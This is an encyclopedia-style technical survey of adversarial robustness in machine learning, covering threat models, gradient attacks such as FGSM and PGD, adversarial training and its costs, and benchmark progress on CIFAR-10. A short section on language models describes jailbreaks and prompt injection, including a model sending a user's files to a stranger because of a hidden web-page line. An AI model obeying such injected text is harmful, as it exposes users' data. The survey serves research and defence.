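# Adversarial robustness of machine learning models: training on adversarial examples and the limits of foreseeing attacks

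## What adversarial robustness means

A machine learning model is adversarially robust if it keeps behaving correctly on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. These inputs are called adversarial examples. They include a spam email with a few innocent words added to get past a filter, and a photograph with faint noise that makes an image model label a cat as a dog. Ordinary accuracy is the share of correct answers on data resembling the training data, so a model can score very well on it and still fail on nearly every input that a competent attacker prepares. The usual remedy, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data. It works well against the attacks that the developers used in training but much less reliably against others, so its success depends heavily on which attacks they foresaw.

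### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's output is. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average loss over many labelled examples. The training program finds which way to adjust them by computing a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly.

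Training adjusts the weights while holding the inputs fixed. An attacker can use the same calculation to adjust the input instead. With the weights fixed, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then brightens or darkens the pixels to increase the loss.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could fool a filter while leaving the message readable. Those filters were linear classifiers, which multiply each input (here, roughly, the presence of a word) by a fixed weight and add up the results.

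*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended the attack to non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks, by following the gradient. The attacker starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score fastest, until the score stops falling. If the file is further from the original than a chosen limit after any step, the attacker pulls it back to the limit.

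Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing content from a PDF can corrupt it, while adding content is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. When the detector was set to give false alarms on 0.5% of clean files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear version of it. An attacker who could not see the detector's weights could train a copy on 100 files, using the detector's outputs as labels, and attack the copy instead, which worked nearly as often.

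At the end of 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep neural networks for image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that on some collections of photographs people could not tell the altered images from the originals, and that one altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or different training data. Because adversarial examples carry over between models, keeping a model secret gives only limited protection.

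### Threat models

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats a threat model as part of any defence. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker free to do anything could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

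An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the defender may care about only one kind of error, classifying a malicious program as harmless.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides the black-box case by whether the outputs include the model's numerical scores or only its final answer. In all these cases, Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with a key, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

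An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as nearly worthless. Existing attacks at their default settings were developed against earlier defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. One such reason is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient uninformative but the inputs that fool the model still exist.

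What the attacker is able to change takes the form of a perturbation set: for each input $x$, the set $S_x$ of all altered versions that the threat model allows. In research on images, $S_x$ usually contains every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and an Lp norm supplies the measure of distance. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value, the three common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

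An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. An L1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which in the PDF attack was the number of added keywords.

Small changes are convenient for researchers because they rarely alter what a picture shows, so the original label stays correct and nobody has to check it. Real attackers may not limit themselves to small changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most defence papers up to then had studied toy games unconnected to any specific security problem. Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also worked on that critique, accept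 that the Lp setting is highly limited. They defend it as a minimum standard because a model that cannot withstand small perturbations will almost certainly fall to a realistic attacker, although withstanding them does not guarantee that it will resist one.

Two surveys from October 2026 apply the same discipline to AI systems that predict or act in the physical world. *Physical AI* (2026) states that attack success rates, the share of attempts on which an attack works, are not comparable across threat models. The success rate of a hidden trigger planted during training measures a different risk from the harm that a printed patch does to a robot's performance. Under the standard in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a study that tests one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can try again.

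### Robust accuracy and average accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker replaces each input with the worst allowed version. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, use a formula that, for a single kind of attack, comes to

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

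Here $f$ is the classifier and $y$ the correct label of $x$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}$ equals 1 if the model labels the altered input $x'$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum runs over the whole perturbation set, so it is 0 if the model mislabels even one altered version of $x$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this minimum over all inputs.

Robustness to noise is a different quantity. It replaces the minimum with a second average, over random changes $\delta$:

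$$\text{accuracy under noise}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big].$$

A few hundred random tests can give a fair estimate of a model's average performance, but very little information about its worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attacker may be able to find the failure by searching for it deliberately.

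Nobody can check every allowed change to an image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which makes about $10^{3780}$ versions of one picture. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable for most practical models. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy against the attacks they ran. The true figure can be lower but not higher, so a model's reported robust accuracy can drop years later, without any change to the model, because somebody has found a better attack. Certification methods prove a lower bound on the true figure, but most of them do not scale to large models or data sets, and they leave a wide gap between the accuracy they can guarantee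 and the accuracy measured under attack.

### A worked example

One example is a linear classifier for those 32 by 32 colour images. It has 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and some of its weights are 0.01 while the rest are −0.01. It labels an image "cat" if the weighted sum is above zero and "dog" if it is below. The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then push the sum the same way, and the total shift is

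$$3072\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose that a coin toss decides the direction of each change. Most of the pushes cancel. A sum of $n$ independent random signs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, so one standard deviation of the shift is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017.$$

The worst-case change lowers a cat picture's score from 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier labels it "dog". For random signs to change the label, their effect on the score would have to be about 29 standard deviations from its mean, which for practical purposes never happens. The two changes differ only in direction and are exactly the same size by all three norms: 8/255 in L∞, about 1.74 in L2 and about 96 in L1.

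The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. The worst-case shift is 55 times the random shift for this small image and about 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In a trained model, the weights may well be smaller when there are more of them, which would shrink both shifts, but the ratio stays the same if the weights are equal in size. The core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for adversarial examples is that very many changes, each too small to notice, add up to one large change in the output.

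A neural network is not linear. Near any one input, though, a linear function approximates its loss, with the entries of the gradient in the role of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which adds to the input the change

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack requires one gradient calculation. It finds the worst case within the L∞ limit for a two-class linear model, but only a first guess for a network. PGD (projected gradient descent) improves that guess by taking repeated steps and pulling the input back into the perturbation set.

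That first guess was enough to make models misclassify most of the attacked images. The error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon=0.25$, where the change to the image is plainly visible but the digits are still readable. With the same limit, a neural network classifying all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, a network of the same family reached an error rate of 87.15% at $\epsilon=0.1$. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training digit networks on random noise of the same maximum size, but it hardly helped. The two networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images, much as the arithmetic above would suggest.

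It is less certain whether near-linearity explains the weakness of neural networks. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this explanation. Images and their attacked versions fell in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still holds for linear classifiers, and the attack works whatever the reason. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that the field had still struggled to fully understand the cause of these vulnerabilities.

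### What changes with language models

A language model takes text of any length and returns text. Attacks on it include jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

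The formula for robust accuracy needs a perturbation set and a test of correctness, and both are hard to specify for language models. Rando and colleagues explain that limiting the change makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces the cat in a picture with something else, the right answer changes too. But a language model should never give instructions for making a weapon, whatever the prompt, so any text is allowed as an attack, including a role-play, a very long conversation, a string of gibberish, or the same request in the past tense. An attacker who has the model's weights can also retrain it.

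Correctness is no easier to define. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers mostly ask another language model to judge the answers. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which such judges were only slightly better than random guessing, and Rando and colleagues note that many set-ups count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Harmful text can also tell the user nothing new, as when the user asks the model to repeat a harmful passage already in the prompt.

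The search is also harder. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be shifted by 8/255 as pixel values can, so gradients give poor guidance. In 2025 skilled people still routinely outperformed automated attacks at breaking language models, whereas automated attacks had done better on images. Schwinn and colleagues point out that in image research, an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so a failure means the test is faulty. Even unlimited automated attacks often failed against language models, so researchers could no longer use this check on their own work.

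Once the perturbation set contains every possible text, a single working jailbreak brings the minimum in the formula to zero, and the measure can no longer be used to compare defences. Researchers instead report attack success rates for a particular attacker making a particular effort. Schwinn and colleagues therefore count computing effort among the attacker's capabilities. Nasr and colleagues prefer to assume large resources, because they consider a defence insecure if a day's work on a cluster of commodity chips can break it. A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to ask how much effort a jailbreak takes, but a researcher should not call a defence robust if it holds only against attackers with few resources.

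### Four things a defender can fail to foresee

Gilmer and colleagues observe that the order in which the attacker and defender move matters a great deal. If the attacker had to settle on a method first, the defender could collect samples of it and train on them. Defence research generally assumes that the defender builds the model first and the attacker then studies it. This defender must predict, and can misjudge, how well the attacker searches, what resources the attacker has, what kind of change the attacker makes and what the attacker wants to achieve.

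A defender who has the right perturbation set may still miss adversarial examples inside it if the search for them is too weak. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers, because their scores were almost flat around most malicious files and the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. The researchers then added a term to the attack that made each file more like known clean ones. This allowed the search to progress, and showed that much of the networks' apparent advantage came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

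An attacker may have a larger budget than the defender planned for, which allows a bigger change of the same kind, more queries or more computing time. In the worked example, a limit of 4/255 allows a shift of at most 0.48, so no attack within that limit can change the classification of the cat picture, which has a score of 0.5. At 8/255, an attack can change it. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against attack strength, because a classifier that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy faster under attack.

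In 2005, as text filters improved, spammers began putting their message in an attached image, where analysis of the email's wording could not find it. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to defeat the software. Image classifiers built to resist small Lp changes can likewise be defeated by other kinds of change, including the simple colour changes, weather effects and stuck-on patches listed by Schwinn and colleagues. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of freedom for the attacker, from making only undetectable changes, through making any change that preserves the content, to submitting any input at all. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside the stated threat model does not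 count as a break of the defence. That standard is fair to the defence's inventors, but it does not protect people who rely on the defence. An unforeseen attack is one of a kind that the defender did not use or plan for. Kaufmann and colleagues measure robustness to such attacks by averaging robust accuracy over many kinds of change that may not be used in training.

A system trained to resist attackers with one goal may not resist attackers with another. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers who want to get something bad past a system unnoticed, those who want to stop it from serving its legitimate users, and those who want to get private information out of it. A spam filter trained against disguised spam may have no protection against somebody who wants it to block a rival's honest email. A language model that reliably refuses its user's harmful requests may still send the user's files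 to a stranger if a line hidden in a web page tells it to.

These four failures are easy to distinguish in image classifiers with a stated perturbation set, but harder to distinguish in language models. If the threat model allows any text, a new style of jailbreak is formally just a better search of the allowed inputs, although it looks like a different kind of change to the people who trained the model. Their description is usually more informative because it identifies what was missing from the training data.

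## Training an image classifier on its own worst-case inputs

The earliest adversarial training of neural networks used one gradient step to make each training example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that step with a longer search for the worst input. They assumed a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the network, and an L∞ limit, which caps how much each pixel can change. Under the strongest attacks they ran, their classifiers kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small photographs, while ordinary networks fell close to zero.

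### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues minimise an average loss, as ordinary training does, but let an attacker alter each input first:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$, which in their experiments is every change with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep even that loss small. The objective closely resembles the formula for robust accuracy, but it uses the loss instead of a count of correct answers. The loss is necessary because a count jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no useful gradient.

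With this objective, the defender specifies a set $S$ of changes but doesn't have to assume how an attacker finds them. If the worst-case loss is close to zero for every input, no change in $S$ fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so the trainer has to approximate it with a search.

### The training loop

The search is PGD, and each of its steps has the form

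$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^t,y))\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_S$ is the projection back into the allowed set, which for an L∞ limit simply clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For every batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It adds to each image a random change from within the limit.
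2. With the weights fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. It moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It clips any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

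For photographs, the limit was 8/255, with seven steps of 2/255, so a pixel with the value 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient points towards a brighter value. The first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the program clips to 108. If changes to other pixels have by then reversed the sign of this pixel's gradient, the next step takes it back to 106. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would have moved it directly to 92 or 108, using one gradient computed at the original image.

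Because the search starts from a random point, it takes a different path each time the same image comes up in training. The program also runs each attack against the model's current weights, which were updated after the previous batch.

To test how well PGD finds worst-case inputs, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much worse inputs than PGD does, but conceded that isolated worse inputs might exist.

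Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) partly checked how close PGD comes to the true worst case in *Fast is better than free*. They used integer programming to compute the exact robust accuracy of small digit classifiers at a perturbation limit of 0.1, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A PGD-trained network scored 97.66% under a PGD attack, but its exact robust accuracy was 96.7%, so the attack had missed about one vulnerable image per hundred tested. At the usual limit of 0.3, the exact calculation took too long to finish.

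### Why the trainer follows the gradient at the worst input

Step 6 treats the altered images as if they were ordinary training data. This looks suspect, because the worst change depends on the weights, and a new set of weights will have a different worst change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies ignoring this dependence. Write $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss on one image. If a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

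$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

Adjusting the weights slightly alters the loss at $\delta^*$ and may also shift the worst change slightly away from $\delta^*$. Because $\delta^*$ is a maximum, that shift barely changes the loss, so the slope of $\phi$ comes only from the first effect. For example, if $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, the worst change is $\delta^*=\theta$ and the worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta)=\theta^2/2$, which has slope $\theta$. Differentiating $g$ with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\delta$ fixed at $\delta^*$ gives the same slope.

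Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds local maxima that may not be global. Mądry and colleagues answer that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. They also argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of changes, so a training step at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that set.

The method is harder to justify when two changes to an image tie for the highest loss. If one change gives the loss $\theta$ and another gives $-\theta$, the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta=0$ a step that lowers either loss raises the other. The corollary that Mądry and colleagues draw from the theorem covers ties as well, but their proof shows only that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, not that moving against it lowers the loss. Their experiments support the method better,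 since the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

### Results on digits and photographs

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 and trained with 40 PGD steps of 0.01. With ordinary training, their network got 99.2% of unaltered digits right and 6.4% of digits attacked with FGSM. With adversarial training, it got 98.8% of unaltered digits right. It scored 93.2% under a 40-step PGD attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. It scored at least 95.7% against attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network.

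The digit network was small enough for the researchers to see how it did this. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each did little more than set every pixel below some brightness to zero, which wipes out small changes to dark pixels. The researchers tried building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image. Thresholding is much less useful for photographs than for digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white.

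The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". The limit was 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained a standard network and a version with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
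|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Standard | on FGSM examples | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Standard | on PGD examples | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | on FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | on PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory".

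Network size mattered a good deal. Under PGD training, the standard network lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy, while the wide one lost 7.9 and was slightly more robust. On digits, PGD training failed on the smallest networks, which gave every image the same label, although they were accurate after ordinary training. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary outside the whole box of allowed changes around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

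The protection is limited to the threat model. The digit network's accuracy fell sharply once the attacker could exceed the L∞ limit of 0.3, and robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. But the protection has lasted within the L∞ limit. In 2020, when stronger attacks had defeated many other defences, Wong and colleagues still described PGD training as empirically robust.

### Why cheaper training fails

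PGD training is slow, and using a faster attack in the inner loop can leave the network vulnerable to PGD. In the rows for FGSM training, the wide network scored 95.1% on FGSM images, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered ones, but 0.0% under PGD.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found this reversal on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. A network they trained and tested on FGSM examples classified up to 88.7% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step changes the image in such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that did not require the correct label, or one with many steps.

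Removing the leak did not make single-step training work. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on a single-step attack that pushes each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, and so doesn't use the correct label. At a limit of 8/255, this raised accuracy on such images from 27.2% to 74.5%. But the trained network scored only 3.0% against the many-step version of the attack, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. They also trained on many-step examples and saw no benefit, which they thought might be because their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues' results on network size are consistent with that guess.

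Wong and colleagues then found a way to make single-step training work. When each FGSM step began from the original image, the CIFAR-10 network finished with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. When each step began from a random point within the limit and had a size of 10/255, the network reached 46.06%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' result. Increasing the step size to 16/255 brought the accuracy back to 0.00%. In the failed runs, the network first became fairly robust and then lost all its robustness within a couple of passes through the training data. Wong and colleagues called this collapse catastrophic overfitting. They argued that FGSM from the original image moves nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, so the network learns to resist only those extreme changes.

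Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested that explanation and rejected it. They trained a network on PGD examples after extending every pixel's change to the full amount, up or down. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of variety in the examples was not the cause.

Their own explanation is that the gradient at the starting point stops predicting the loss elsewhere within the limit. FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear there. They measured this by comparing the gradient at an image with the one at a random point nearby, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. In one run, at about the 23rd pass through the data, the agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped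 from 43.5% to 86.7%. Training had produced a network on which FGSM no longer worked, a form of gradient masking. In a tiny network with four filters, the researchers traced the collapse to one filter that amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero restored most of the agreement between gradients.

On this account, a random start helps only because it makes the average change smaller, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well, at 45.35% against 45.60%. The random start worked for limits up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. A penalty on disagreement between gradients prevented this collapse at every limit tested, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

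A defender could also save time by computing adversarial examples in advance on other networks and adding them to the training data. Mądry and colleagues report that this does not stop a white-box attacker, because PGD reliably finds new examples for the trained network. The stored examples exploit weak points of the networks used to compute them, so they can miss those that the new network develops during training.

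### What robustness costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is its computing time, which has also proved the easiest to reduce. An attack with $N$ steps adds $N$ gradient calculations to each update of the weights. Wong and colleagues estimated that, on their graphics card, Mądry and colleagues' published program would take 4,966 minutes, more than three days, to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. Lower-precision arithmetic and a better learning-rate schedule cut the time for PGD training to 17.5 minutes, with a robust accuracy of 45%. Replacing PGD with FGSM from a random start cut it further, to 6.3 minutes. Nearly all of the saving came from general improvements in training that carry no risk of catastrophic overfitting.

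A second drawback is that training for too long makes the network less robust on new images. Ordinary networks, by contrast, usually keep improving on new images, or at least get no worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end, even as the loss on attacked training images kept shrinking. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The network becomes robust around the particular training images, and this robustness carries over less and less to new ones. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, the decline is gradual and also affects training with strong attacks.

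The remedy is to stop training early. This let Mądry and colleagues' original method match the published result of TRADES, a 2019 method that many researchers had considered a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the algorithmic gains since 2017.

Lower clean accuracy has been harder to avoid. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that it may be inevitable for some tasks, and prove that it is for an artificial one. In that task, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

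With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of $0.03y$ is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will use that average. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can move the mean to $-0.03y$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1.

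No cleverer classifier escapes this. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature is right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who may shift each feature by $2\eta$. For $p=0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99%, the bound is 19%.

The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs errs on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features over the strong one at least four times out of five. Suppose an attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses its weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish the result from an input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so it again follows the weak features at least four times out of five, and is now wrong. The strong feature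 is right on 95% of inputs, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of these right under attack, which is 19% of all inputs.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard kind of linear classifier, adversarial training produces this solution, while ordinary training produces one with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. More data would not remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data distribution.

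Photographs may not resemble this distribution. People recognise objects accurately and are hard to fool with small changes, which suggests that a classifier with both qualities is possible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the fragile features that networks use. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when training removes those features.

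Results so far are consistent with their view. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Only two of the robust models were more accurate on clean images, both by less than half a percentage point. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images, close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no published figure was available for the same one, but excluding them hardly changes the CIFAR-10 average.

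Robust training also seems to need more data, as Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018. Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for overfitting, and only adding extra images without human labels could improve on early stopping. Even then, the results varied widely from one point in training to the next.

### Predictive but fragile features

In the artificial task, the classifier's weakness comes from features that do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the same is true of real images. In their view, standard data sets contain many patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, so networks learn these "non-robust features", which an attacker can alter without a person noticing.

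The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the changes in adversarial examples carry real information. The researchers slightly altered each training image so that an ordinary network misclassified it. They then relabelled the images with those wrong classes and trained a new network on them. To a person, nearly every label in this training set was wrong. The new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of those classes.

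*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that this account explains why adversarial examples carry over between networks. If the fragile features are in the data, separately trained networks will learn many of the same ones, and one attack will work on all of them. The account also fits the loss of clean accuracy, since adversarial training discourages the use of information that helps on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues had found more direct evidence on handwritten digits. A standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one gave them none. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone, without adversarial examples, also produced a robust classifier.

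Preetum Nakkiran's "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", published in the journal *Distill* in 2019, objected to the account given by Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploited quirks of one particular network and did not carry over to others. A new network trained on these examples with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about real images. This shows that some adversarial examples contain no predictive features, which is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that others do. Removing every fragile feature from the data would therefore still not guarantee a robust network.

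*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. If this is right, the cause lies in how the network stores what it has learned. No explanation is generally accepted yet.

### CIFAR-10 robustness from 2017 to 2026

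Researchers track progress on CIFAR-10 with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and a black-box method, and it accepts results from adaptive attacks where AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness. Scores under AutoAttack tend to be a little lower than under PGD alone. For example, a fast training method by Wong and colleagues reached about 46% in their own tests, but *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that their model scores 43.21% on the leaderboard.

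The highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's July 2026 figures is 75.28%, achieved by a very large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the same images without an attack. None of the models in Bunzel's comparison was newer than 2024, so the record on this benchmark appears to have stood for about two years.

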